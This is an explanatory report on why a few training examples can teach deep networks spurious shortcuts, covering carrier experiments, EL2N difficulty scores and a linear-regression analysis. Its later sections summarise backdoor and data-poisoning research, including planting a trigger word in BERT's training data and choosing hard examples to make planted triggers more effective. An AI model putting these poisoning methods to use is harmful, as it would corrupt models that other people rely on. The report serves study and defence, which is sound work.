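# Why a small set of training examples may drive spurious correlations in deep networks

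## What is a spurious correlation, and what would it mean for a few examples to drive it?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that a model learns from its training data and then uses, even though the feature does not determine the label. The models discussed here are mostly deep networks, which turn an input such as a photograph into a prediction through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic, called weights, using examples with known labels. A network that has learned a spurious correlation can do very well on data that resemble its training set but fail when the feature and the label no longer occur together.

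*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which a network is trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training photographs stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The network reduces its training error by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels, and then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. The example is based on a real observation in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which showed recognition software that correctly identified cows on Alpine pasture but missed or misclassified cows on a beach.

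In this case the animal is the core feature, the part of the input that determines the label. The grass or sand is the shortcut, which many papers call the spurious feature. A cow on grass is an aligned example, because the shortcut agrees with the label, and a cow on sand is a conflicting example, because sand usually appears with camels. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures this by dividing how often a background occurs within a class by how often it occurs in the whole dataset. The ratio is above 1 for aligned examples and below 1 for conflicting ones. If half the photographs show cows and half show camels, and 95% of each animal stand on their usual ground, the ratio is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for cows on grass and 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for cows on sand.

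Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we don't expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Whether the correlation between cows and grass is spurious therefore depends on where the network will be used, and we can't determine it from a single photograph. A classifier that uses the ground to tell cows from camels loses no accuracy if it only ever sees the same pastures and deserts.

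### How training picks up a shortcut

Training starts from a loss, a number that is large when the network's answer on an example is poor. For classification the common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Ordinary training looks for weights $w$ that make the average loss over all $N$ examples small:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(y_i, f(x_i; w))$$

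Here $x_i$ is a photograph, $y_i$ its label and $f$ the network. Gradient descent trains the network in many small steps, each moving the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest on a batch of examples.

The formula doesn't account for why a feature helps. For example, a training set might contain 500 photographs of cows, 95% of them on grass, and 500 of camels, 95% of them on sand. A network that gives each label a probability of 50% has an average loss of about 0.69. A network that uses only the ground, predicting "cow" with 95% probability on grass and "camel" with 95% probability on sand, has an average loss of about 0.20. The background alone therefore removes about 70% of the loss, and gradient descent follows that reduction just as it would follow one that came from the animals' features, such as horns and humps.

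Most of the remaining loss comes from the conflicting photographs. Each has a loss of about 3, compared with about 0.05 for each aligned photograph, so the 50 conflicting photographs account for three quarters of the total loss even though they are only a twentieth of the set.

The residual, the gap between an example's label and the network's current prediction, makes that unevenness easier to follow. If the label is a vector $y$ with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and the prediction is a vector of probabilities $p(x)$, then under cross-entropy $p(x) - y$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's raw outputs. The residual therefore affects how much an example changes the weights, and a photograph that the network already classifies correctly and confidently hardly changes them.

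*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) uses the residual to score each training example. The score, called EL2N, is the residual's expected length, $\mathbb{E}\,\|p(x) - y\|_2$, measured early in training and averaged over ten runs. If the network gives a cow photograph a 90% chance of being a cow, the residual is (−0.1, 0.1) and its length is 0.14. At 20%, the residual is (−0.8, 0.8) and its length is 1.13. The paper justifies the score with a bound on how much leaving an example out of one training step can change how fast the loss falls on any other example. The change is at most a constant times the length of the omitted example's gradient, which the residual's length approximates under some simplifying conditions. The bound is only an upper limit, since the gradients of high-scoring examples can point in directions that cancel.

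People often treat EL2N as a measure of difficulty, which is risky when the data contain a shortcut. Core difficulty, which matters later in this report, is how hard an example's core feature is to learn, leaving any shortcut aside. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, computed EL2N scores for bird photographs with and without their backgrounds and found that the scores changed significantly. An ordinary bird can score higher than an unusual one purely because of its background. Dharmasiri and colleagues likewise found that EL2N picks out conflicting examples well above chance on five datasets. To measure core difficulty, an experimenter therefore has to compute EL2N on data without the shortcut, or separate core difficulty from the shortcut's effect in some other way.

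### Measuring the reliance

Average accuracy hides the problem, as a made-up test of 2,000 photographs shows.

| Group | Type | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | aligned | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Cow on sand | conflicting | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Camel on sand | aligned | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Camel on grass | conflicting | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | | 2,000 | 1,912 | 95.6% |

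The network's average accuracy is 95.6%. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut where it does worst, is 40%. If both animals appeared equally often on both kinds of ground, the same network would average 74%.

Another measure, the spurious misclassification rate, is how often the network assigns test examples of one class to another class when they carry that other class's shortcut. For cows on sand it is 60%. With two classes, this rate is 100% minus the accuracy on the same examples, but with more classes the two measures can differ. If the network calls a cow on sand a horse, the error lowers worst-group accuracy but is not evidence that the sand misled the network. The spurious misclassification rate excludes that error because it counts only the cows on sand that the network calls camels.

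Three benchmarks recur in this research, all in the form that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave them. Waterbirds consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto land or water, with 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces in which the label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the shortcut is gender (its annotations also cover eyeglasses and much else, so other pairings are possible). MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, with a label for whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and with negation words such as "never" as a shortcut to "contradicts". Sagawa and colleagues trained standard networks on each in the ordinary way:

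| Benchmark | Training examples | Smallest group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 (waterbirds on land) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 (blond men) | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 (entailment with negation) | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The same networks classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly, even in their worst group. They fitted the conflicting examples but still failed on new ones of the same type. Much of that fit was probably memorization, which means fitting an example using details specific to it that don't help with other examples.

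The Waterbirds test set has as many birds of each type on land as on water, and Sagawa and colleagues reweighted their average to match the uneven group proportions of the training set. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (Zhang, Pang and Mauw, 2025) reports a Waterbirds network with an average accuracy of 81.08% and an accuracy of 34.41% in one group. It would be a mistake to compare that average with 97.3% without checking the weighting and the training.

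### Simplicity bias and the usual picture

Lower loss explains why a network might use the grass, but not why it would use the grass instead of the cow, which predicts the label better. The common answer is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple features first. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, illustrate this with white swans and bears. Colour separates the swans from all bears except polar bears, while shape separates them almost perfectly but needs a more complicated rule. They built artificial datasets in which a feature counts as simpler if its decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces, and found that networks relied only on the simplest feature, on some datasets even when it was less predictive. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network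 Architectures*, theorise that this bias arises because, under certain conditions, gradient descent moves through stages, and at each stage the network behaves like a smaller one with only a few working units.

How strong simplicity bias is, and whether it hurts, depends on the setting. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, where a complex rule takes longer to describe but slightly shortens the description of every example. The simple shortcut gives the shorter total description when there is little data, and the complex rule does when there is enough. The choice of optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates, matters too. In a digit-recognition experiment in *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), plain stochastic gradient descent did better than the newer optimizer Muon when a misleading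 pixel was faint, but worse when it was bright. Definitions of "simple" also vary. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, take it to mean the directions in which a network's internal representations vary most, and they reduced reliance on shortcuts by rescaling all directions to vary equally.

Put simplicity together with average loss and the usual picture of spurious correlations follows. The network learns the shortcut because it is simple and because most examples of a class carry it, about 95% in Waterbirds. Fazla and Hashemi derive a condition of this form in a simplified model: the network learns the shortcut faster at first if

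$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature and $\alpha$ is the share of aligned examples. At $\alpha = 0.95$ the shortcut keeps nine tenths of its strength, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ it keeps none. In a network that they trained on Waterbirds, the response to the background did settle much faster than the response to the bird. The condition contains only the proportion of aligned examples. Which examples they are makes no difference to it.

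The newer claim departs from the usual picture on this point. In 2025 NC State's *New Technique Overcomes Spurious Correlations Problem in AI*, a university press release, reported that researchers had traced learned spurious correlations to a very small subset of the training data. Jung-Eun Kim, one of the researchers, suspects that the examples hardest to make out are responsible. The release describes a network that identifies dogs by their collars because many of the dogs wear one, which fits the usual picture. The new idea is that a handful of those collared dogs might cause most of the network's reliance on collars. It would be a different departure from the usual picture if the network learned to rely on collars when hardly any dogs in the training set wore them.

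### Three claims and their experiments

"A few examples drive the spurious correlation" can mean that a few examples are enough for the network to learn the shortcut, that some examples contribute far more than others to its reliance on the shortcut, or that the network stops relying on the shortcut when a few examples are removed. Each of these claims needs its own experiment.

To find out whether a few examples are enough to make a network associate grass with cows, an experimenter has to add them to training data that contains no grass. The experimenter could start with images of cows and camels on bare ground, put grass behind a small number of the cows, train a network, and test it on camels standing on grass. The results should be compared with those of a network trained without any grass, since that network may also misclassify camels on grass.

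Suppose ten images of cows on grass are enough to make a network call a camel on grass a cow. Any ten cows might have had the same effect. To show that some examples matter more than others, the experimenter has to train a second network with different cows, keeping the number of cows and the patch of grass the same. If the two networks differ in how often they call a camel on grass a cow, and the difference is larger than the variation between repeated runs, the choice of cows caused it.

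Whether removing a few examples removes the reliance is a question about what stays behind, and it takes deletion followed by fresh training. A toy calculation shows how the answers can come apart. Say that a hard-to-recognise cow on grass adds 20 units of push towards "grass means cow", that an ordinary one adds 1, and that the network relies on grass once the total passes 100. (Real networks will not add up so neatly.)

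- With 10 hard cows and 990 ordinary ones, the hard cows are enough by themselves and each counts twenty times as much as an ordinary cow. Delete all ten and 990 units remain, so the reliance survives.
- With 3 hard cows and 60 ordinary ones, the total is 120. Deleting the three leaves 60 and the reliance goes, yet those three could never have taught the shortcut alone.
- If every cow adds 20 units, six cows are enough and no cow matters more than any other.

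An example's influence is the effect of leaving it out of training, which can be estimated without retraining. Estimates for single examples aren't enough to predict the effect of removing a group, as the 990 ordinary cows illustrate.

Data pruning, the removal of chosen examples before training or retraining, needs one more control because deleting aligned examples also changes the balance between aligned and conflicting ones. The Waterbirds training set has 56 waterbirds on land and about nineteen times as many on water. If all but 56 of those on water were removed, the two backgrounds would be equally common among waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy might well rise regardless of which ones were removed. The fair comparison is with a network trained after deleting the same number of examples at random from the same group.

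## How few examples are enough to teach a network a shortcut?

The claim that a few examples are enough is the easiest of these to test, because the experimenter decides how many training examples carry the shortcut. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) ran the original experiment on three standard image datasets with ten classes each: MNIST (60,000 training images of handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (60,000 training thumbnails of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small colour training photographs of animals and vehicles).

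Yang and colleagues chose a target class, such as the zeros in MNIST, picked some of its training images at random and added the same pattern to the pixel values of each. No other training image had the pattern. These altered images, or carriers, are aligned examples because the pattern always comes with the same label. They tested 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20, 100 and larger numbers of carriers, up to 5,000 in the two larger datasets and 1,000 in CIFAR-10. For each setting, they trained five networks from different random seeds, which determine things like the starting weights and the order of the examples.

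The experiments used seven patterns. Three were small marks of increasing strength. Three were random noise over the whole image, with maximum pixel values of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 (where 1 is full brightness). Each pixel's value was drawn at random once, between 0 and the maximum, and reused in every image that carried the pattern. The seventh resembled the digit one, to test whether a network would learn to link the shape of a one with the label "zero".

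To measure the result they defined a spurious score. Write $p_c(x)$ for the probability that the network gives to the target class on a test image $x$. The score is the share of test images for which adding the pattern raises that probability by more than a threshold:

$$p_c(x + \text{pattern}) - p_c(x) > \frac{1}{\text{number of classes}}$$

With ten classes, the threshold is 0.1. If a network gives a handwritten seven a 2% chance of being a zero without the pattern and a 13% chance with it, that seven counts towards the score even though the network still classifies it as a seven. The score is therefore more sensitive than the spurious misclassification rate, which counts only images whose predicted class changes.

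The score for the strongest random pattern rose significantly when the number of training images containing it increased from zero to three. This held on all three datasets and for both target classes in each. In some cases, one such image among 60,000 was enough. Networks also learned the pattern that looked like a one. On CIFAR-10, they learned patterns even though training randomly shifted and flipped the images, which moved the patterns.

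Weaker patterns generally had to appear in more training examples before the network learned them. Yang and colleagues measured the size of each pattern as the average distance between an image with it and the same image without it, and found that size correlated closely with the average score (0.91 on MNIST, 0.84 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.98 on CIFAR-10). On CIFAR-10, the strongest random pattern measured 23.2 and the faintest small mark 0.84. The figure of one to three examples thus comes from a pattern that changes almost every pixel, far more of the image than a pair of eyeglasses would.

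It takes more carriers to change the network's answers. Yang and colleagues also added the pattern to test images from all the other classes and measured accuracy on those. The strong patterns lowered accuracy even with no carriers in the training set, because networks handle such unfamiliar noise badly. Accuracy began to fall further at about 10 to 100 carriers, or roughly 0.02% to 0.2% of the training set, though some patterns required many more. (The percentages printed in the paper are smaller and don't match its counts.) Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, staying between 97.6% and 98.3% on MNIST and between 87.6% and 89.3% on CIFAR-10 across all the networks.

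The type of network seemed to matter too. Plain fully connected networks learned the strongest of the small marks from fewer than 100 images containing it, and a small convolutional network, which scans the image with local filters, needed slightly more. Larger convolutional networks barely learned it. Yang and colleagues attributed this to architecture, but they trained the fully connected networks only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and the larger convolutional ones only on CIFAR-10, so the difference may come partly from the images. Size alone does not explain the difference, since VGG16, with 134 million parameters, was slightly less affected than ResNet20, which has 270,000.

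### Natural backgrounds

Noise added to a digit doesn't represent a natural background, such as grass behind a cow, very well, so Yang and colleagues repeated the test with NICO++, a collection of photographs labeled by object and context (autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock or water). In each trial, they removed every training photograph with a particular context, then put back a few from one chosen class. They trained a network that had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large general photograph collection, and counted how many test photographs of other classes in that context it assigned to the chosen class.

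Ten photographs were enough for a significant increase in five of the nine trials. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.5 significant trials out of nine, so the effect is real. Bicycles on grass took twenty photographs, and by a hundred every trial with grass or dim light showed an effect. A significant increase can still be small, and the number of significant trials doesn't measure how many photographs the network got wrong.

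In one respect, the design also makes the shortcut easy to learn. It removes every other photograph with the context, so the training set has no conflicting examples, whereas Waterbirds has a few.

### A single marked image

Yang and colleagues mention a face classifier, studied by Leino and Fredrikson in 2020, whose training set included a picture of Tony Blair in front of a pink background. The classifier then gave the label "Tony Blair" a higher probability on any picture with a pink background.

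Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022) studied this extreme case systematically in *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks*. Their motivating example was a hospital that removes patients' names from its X-rays but misses one. They drew a five-by-five-pixel letter near the corner of one training image in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, trained a network, and then put the same letter on other images of that class. For comparison, they also put random patches of the same size on those images, because any patch can shift a network's output a little.

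In the five clearest of 100 cases on MNIST, the probability of the marked image's label was 4 to 6 percentage points higher with the letter than with a random patch. The five clearest cases on CIFAR-10 showed similar differences. In some other cases the difference was negative, and for the same marked image it could change sign from one random seed to another. So a single example sometimes teaches the shortcut, but whether it does depends partly on the random seed.

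The effect began early in training, so stopping early didn't prevent it. Neither did dropout (switching off random connections during training), data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies) or batch normalization (rescaling the signals inside the network). On CIFAR-10 the average effect was larger with each of these, although Hartley and Tsaftaris averaged only over the cases where the effect was positive. They suggest that augmentation turns one marked image into many slightly different ones.

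Adding the letter also changed how much the image mattered in training. Hartley and Tsaftaris estimated each image's self-influence, which is how much training on an image lowers the loss on that image. When they added the letter to the MNIST image with the lowest self-influence, that image's self-influence rose from practically zero to the level of the highest. They tried this on only one image of each kind.

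In a follow-up, *Neural networks memorise personal information from one sample*, Hartley, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) trained many networks that differed only in their random seed. They counted a network as having memorized the mark if the mark significantly raised the average probability of its label.

| Training set | Networks | Share that memorized the mark | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
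| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 20% | 40 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 46% | 3 points |
| CelebA | 10 | 80% | 1 point |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 10 | 60% | 0.7 points |

These shares are probably too high. The test compares marked images with clean ones but omits the random patches used in the earlier study. A network trained without the mark could therefore pass if the mark happened to shift its output in the right direction. The average effect on real photographs and X-rays is also tiny. A rise of 0.7 points would seldom change a diagnosis, but it matters if the mark is a patient's name and somebody wants to know whether that patient was in the data.

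*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) reports a partial replication. They trained a small network on the dogs, ships and automobiles in CIFAR-10 and put a coloured patch on a growing share of the dogs. As the share grew, the network soon began to classify ships with the patch as dogs, though no ship had the patch in training. It still recognised dogs without the patch until nearly every training dog had one. The experiment is weaker evidence about very small numbers of examples, since even 5% of CIFAR-10's 5,000 training dogs is 250 images.

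### Why the number matters so little

Ten images among 60,000 can have more than one six-thousandth of the full set's effect on a network. Their effect would be proportional to their number if the other 59,990 images counteracted the shortcut. Most don't, because they don't contain the pattern, and the network can change its response to the pattern without changing its predictions on them.

Linear regression makes this exact. Suppose that a model has already fitted the core features as well as it can, and hold that fit fixed. Let $e_i$ be the residual that it leaves on example $i$, here the label minus the prediction. Now add one more input, the shortcut coordinate $x_i$. For the $k$ carriers it equals $s$, the size of the shortcut, plus some random noise, and for the other examples it is noise alone, with mean zero and variance $v$. The model chooses the weight $w$ on this coordinate to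 make the following as small as possible:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(e_i - w x_i)^2 + L w^2$$

The last term is a ridge penalty, which makes large weights costly. Its counterpart in network training is weight decay. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

$$w = \frac{\sum_i x_i e_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + L}$$

In the numerator, each carrier contributes $s$ times its residual, which makes $ksr$ in total if $r$ is the carriers' mean residual. The noise is unrelated to the residuals, so its contributions roughly cancel. In the denominator the carriers contribute $ks^2$ and the noise contributes $nv$. Therefore

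$$w \approx \frac{k s r}{k s^2 + n v + L}$$

Take $s = 1$, $n = 60{,}000$ and no penalty. The weight then depends on the number of carriers and the noise as follows:

| Noise variance $v$ | 1 carrier | 10 carriers | 100 carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00r | 1.00r | 1.00r |
| 0.0001 | 0.14r | 0.63r | 0.94r |
| 0.01 | 0.002r | 0.02r | 0.14r |

The weight's ceiling is $r/s$, where the shortcut accounts for all of the carriers' mean residual. In the middle row $nv$ is 6, so six carriers bring the weight halfway to that ceiling, and going from 10 to 100 carriers raises it by only half. Near the ceiling, an extra carrier of the same kind has almost no residual left, so it hardly moves the weight.

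The size of the training set enters the formula only through $nv$. If the coordinate doesn't vary at all outside the carriers, one example sets the weight, whether there are a hundred others or a billion. Bacha and George work through a case where a single training example has a non-zero value $c$ on some coordinate. With a ridge penalty $\lambda$, the weight is $c^2/(c^2+\lambda)$, which doesn't depend on $n$. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved more generally that one training example can be enough to plant a backdoor in either type of model. They also proved that a linear model's ordinary behaviour stays the same if the other data don't vary in the backdoor's direction.

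Real images can come close to this. The corners of MNIST digits are almost always black, so $v$ is near zero for a mark in the corner. Yang and colleagues plotted the largest weight leaving each pixel of a fully connected network. The corner weights were negligible with no carriers and grew visibly as the number of carriers rose from 10 to 100 and 2,000. The corners of CIFAR-10 photographs vary from picture to picture, which may partly explain why small marks failed there.

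The size of the pattern matters more than the number of carriers. Adding the shortcut to a test image changes the prediction by $sw$, so the change depends on $s^2$. The strongest random pattern on MNIST had a size of about 15. With $s = 15$ and $v$ still at 0.0001, a single carrier changes the prediction by $225/231$, or 97%, of $r$, compared with 14% at $s = 1$. This fits both the correlation between size and spurious score and the finding that one to three carriers suffice only for strong patterns.

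With a single weak carrier, noise can outweigh the shortcut's effect because the noise contributions in the numerator cancel only on average. In the middle row of the table, the remaining noise typically moves the weight up or down by about 0.35 times the typical residual, more than twice the effect of one carrier. This scatter falls to 0.15 at ten carriers and 0.02 at a hundred. A single example therefore teaches a shortcut reliably only if the shortcut is large or the other examples hardly vary in the shortcut's direction.

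### The jump at zero, and why regularization is only a partial remedy

Yang and colleagues analysed a linear model of this type in which the two classes are equally common and a share $\gamma$ of one class carries the shortcut. When examples with the shortcut are rare, their equations reduce to the formula above with $k/n = \gamma/2$. They describe the result as a phase transition at $\gamma = 0$, where the effect of the shortcut rises very steeply as soon as any examples carry it, and then flattens. The curve is in fact smooth unless $v$ and $L$ are both zero, but its steep part ends at around $ks^2 = nv + L$. When $s^2$ is large compared with $v$, that is a tiny share of the data, so the rise looks like a jump on a graph running from 0% to 100% of the examples.

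Both $v$ and $L$ are in the denominator, which suggests two remedies. Adding random noise to the training inputs raises $v$, and weight decay raises $L$. The penalty $L$ shrinks the weight on a feature much more if the feature occurs in few examples than if it occurs in all of them. With ten carriers of size 1, a penalty of $L = 600$ would cut the weight from 0.63r to 0.02r, while a core feature of the same size, present in all 60,000 examples, would lose only about 1% of its weight.

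In Yang and colleagues' network experiments, input noise and weight decay at well-chosen strengths both lowered the spurious score and raised accuracy on images with the pattern, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training step, didn't help unless it also reduced accuracy. None of these methods removed the shortcut completely, nor did two attempts to delete the carriers' effect after training.

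The formula gives some idea why. A finite penalty never brings the weight to zero, and a large pattern overwhelms it: with ten carriers of size 15, $ks^2$ is 2,250, and the penalty of 600 still leaves 79% of the effect. The remedies also weaken the core fit. In Yang and colleagues' model, if the core feature has size $c$ and noise variance $u$, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per example, a small share of carriers leaves

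$$r \approx \frac{u + \lambda}{u + \lambda + c^2}$$

Raising either $u$ or $\lambda$ increases $r$, which leaves more residual for the shortcut to fit. The effect is minor at modest strengths, but it limits how strongly the remedy can be applied.

Hartley and colleagues tested the effect of noise more directly, using an artificial dataset called two moons. Its points form two interlocking crescents in a plane, one for each class. Every point has a third coordinate of 0 except one, which has a third coordinate of 1. Of 500 networks, 82.6% memorized that point's third coordinate. When Hartley and colleagues added noise to the third coordinate of the other points, the share fell to 41.4%. In their image experiments, they found no significant reduction in memorization from weight decay, dropout or the other usual methods. But they compared the methods by the highest score in ten runs, which a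 single unusual run can determine. Yang and colleagues varied the strength of each method and averaged over seeds, so their result is the better guide to what weight decay can do.

### What a linear model leaves out

A linear model receives the shortcut as an input, but a deep network has to learn a detector for it from pixels. Hartley and Tsaftaris found signs of such a detector in the second-to-last layer of their fully connected networks, where one unit responded to the letter and not to random patches. The formula doesn't account for how easily a given architecture learns a detector. It also has only one solution for a given dataset, so it can't explain why some networks learn the mark with one random seed and ignore it with another.

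Assuming that the core fit stays fixed is a more serious simplification, because a network learns both features at once and the shortcut can affect how well it learns the core feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a network whose core task is XOR, where the label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign and neither input alone predicts it. It finds that a number of examples that is enough to learn XOR alone is not enough when a simple linear shortcut is present. Even in plain regression, the two features can overlap. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) shows that reliance on the shortcut then depends on the strength of regularization and on how much the shortcut still varies once the core feature is accounted for. This remaining variation is large for an autumn background that occurs with all sorts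 of objects and small for one that the object almost determines.

Part of the formula does carry over to richer models. Bombari and Mondelli (2023), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, studied two simplified models of wide neural networks that can fit every training label exactly. Take a training image $x$ with label $y$, and let $x'$ be an image with the same background but an unrelated object. If $f_{-}$ is the model trained without $x$, then adding $x$ to the training set changes the prediction on $x'$ to approximately

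$$f(x') = f_{-}(x') + \gamma_f\,\bigl(y - f_{-}(x)\bigr)$$

The number $\gamma_f$ measures how similar the two images are in the model's internal representation, and it depends on the architecture. The bracket is the residual the model would have on $x$ if it had never trained on $x$. In the one-carrier linear case, $s^2/(s^2 + nv + L)$ replaces $\gamma_f$ and $r$ replaces the bracket. Bombari and Mondelli conclude that models which generalize better memorize backgrounds less, because they leave smaller residuals on examples they haven't seen. Their results with ordinary networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were consistent with this.

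The residual differs from one example to the next, so on this account a carrier that the rest of the data can't explain should teach the shortcut more strongly than one that the rest of the data can explain. Hartley and Tsaftaris looked for a similar effect by comparing marked images with very high and very low self-influence. They found a weak correlation with memorization of the letter on MNIST (0.43) and none on Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10. But they used only about thirty marked images per dataset, and the outcome varied a lot with the random seed, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

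## Does it matter which examples carry the shortcut?

In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) marked a hundred images from the easiest and hardest ends of a difficulty ranking, whereas Hartley and Tsaftaris had marked one image at a time.

### A line on easy and hard images

They first trained ResNet20, a small convolutional network, on unaltered CIFAR-10 and computed an EL2N score for every image after the tenth epoch, or pass through the training data. They then made two versions of the dataset, each with the same vertical line drawn down the middle of 100 images from one class, which is 2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set. One version had the line on the 100 images with the lowest scores, and the other had it on the 100 with the highest. They trained a network on each version for 160 epochs.

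The line sets a column of pixels to full brightness in one colour channel, which changes 32 of the 3,072 numbers in an image. Mulchandani and Kim used three strengths, with stronger lines covering a larger area. They measured the spurious misclassification rate on test images of a second class, all with the line added: ships that the network called dogs, for instance, if the carriers were dogs. (The paper calls the two classes only c1 and c2.)

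The spurious misclassification rate reached almost 100% when the hardest images carried the line, and even the weakest line had a large effect. With the line in the easiest images instead, the rate ended near zero, even for the strongest line. This difference is far too large to be variation between runs, so it must come from the choice of images. The result for the easy images is also a check on the test, because it shows that the line doesn't make a network misclassify ships as dogs unless the network has learned to use it.

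The networks learned the shortcut early in both versions. With easy carriers, they learned it within the first couple of epochs and misclassified many test images during the first half of training, but the misclassification rate fell in the second half. With hard carriers, the rate stayed the same or rose. Mulchandani and Kim conclude that a network can overcome the shortcut when the carriers' core features are easy, presumably because it no longer relies on the line once it recognises the objects.

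The timing of the recovery suggests that it may depend on smaller training steps. The learning rate, which sets the step size, fell tenfold at epoch 80, halfway through training. If training had stopped at epoch 60, the easy images would have looked harmful too.

Mulchandani and Kim also put the line on groups of 100 images at intermediate levels of difficulty. The spurious misclassification rate grew faster than linearly from the easiest group to the hardest. It is tempting to read this as meaning that an image twice as hard has more than twice the effect, but the experiment doesn't establish that, for two reasons:

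- The groups are in rank order. If EL2N scores bunch together among the easy images and spread out among the hard ones, a curve that bends upwards against rank could be much straighter against the scores themselves.
- The rate counts only images whose predicted class changes. Suppose that most ships need 6 units of push before the network calls them dogs. Groups that supply 1, 3 and 5 units would then cause hardly any errors and a group that supplies 7 would cause a great many, although the push rises by the same amount each time.

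The experiment's high concentration of hard carriers also matters. A random 100 images from a class of 5,000 would include only two of the hardest 100 on average. In separate runs, Mulchandani and Kim drew the line on randomly chosen images, and the rate was 58.0% with a strong shortcut and 13.76% with a weak one. Networks therefore also learn the shortcut when its carriers are a mixture of easy and hard images, but we can't tell from these runs whether the few hard ones were responsible. Their deletion experiments address that question.

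### One word at the end of a sentence

Mulchandani and Kim repeated the experiment with MultiNLI and BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. They removed every training example with a negation word and scored the rest for difficulty after the fifth epoch. They then added "never" to the end of 100 examples labeled "contradicts", again either the easiest or the hardest. These made up 0.17% of the 57,498 examples in the class and 0.05% of all 191,504. They also added "never" to test examples from the other two classes.

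| Training examples with "never" | Worst-group accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.42% | |
| 100 easiest | 55.22% | 12.2 |
| 100 hardest | 1.04% | 66.4 |

The hard examples did more than five times as much damage as the easy ones. But the easy ones still did some, which doesn't fit the paper's statement that samples with simple core features "do not contribute to spurious correlations". The three accuracies come without a measure of spread, so part of the 12-point loss could be chance. Probably not all of it is, since the worst-group accuracy of the networks Mulchandani and Kim trained on ordinary MultiNLI varied by only about 0.3 points. It would be fairer to say that easy examples contribute much less than hard ones.

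"Never" is also an odd choice for a feature that is supposed to be irrelevant to the label. If the second sentence is "The shop is open", adding "never" arguably makes it contradict a first sentence that it used to follow from. This may partly explain why accuracy was only 67.42% without any carriers. The word's meaning can't explain the difference between easy and hard carriers, because all three networks were given the same test. But it could explain some of the harm from the easy ones, since BERT probably associated "never" with contradiction before it was trained on any of them, and an arbitrary word might need harder carriers.

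The 1.04% is surprisingly low next to the 65.9% that Mulchandani and Kim report for ordinary MultiNLI, where far more of the contradictions carry the shortcut. This is likely because ordinary MultiNLI also has conflicting examples, while the altered version has none. The shortcut is also more uniform in the altered version, where it is always one word in the same place. A hundred hard examples in a natural dataset would probably do far less harm.

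### Other patterns and networks

The best independent support comes from security research on backdoors, which are shortcuts deliberately planted in the training data. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) also ranked CIFAR-10 images by EL2N. They added a wave pattern to 10% of one class, left the labels unchanged and trained a larger network, ResNet18. The pattern misled the network on test images more often when the training images carrying it were harder, and choosing the hardest images worked better than choosing at random.

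However, random carriers still misled the network on about 60% of test images. Nguyen and colleagues used 500 carriers, five times as many as Mulchandani and Kim, and the wave covers the whole image. Their experiment therefore supports the ordering by difficulty, but not the idea that ordinary carriers have little effect.

*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (2022) reached a similar conclusion with a different measure of difficulty, how many times the network forgets a carrier during training by getting it right and then wrong again. Removing carriers that were never forgotten, up to 40% of all carriers, barely weakened the shortcut.

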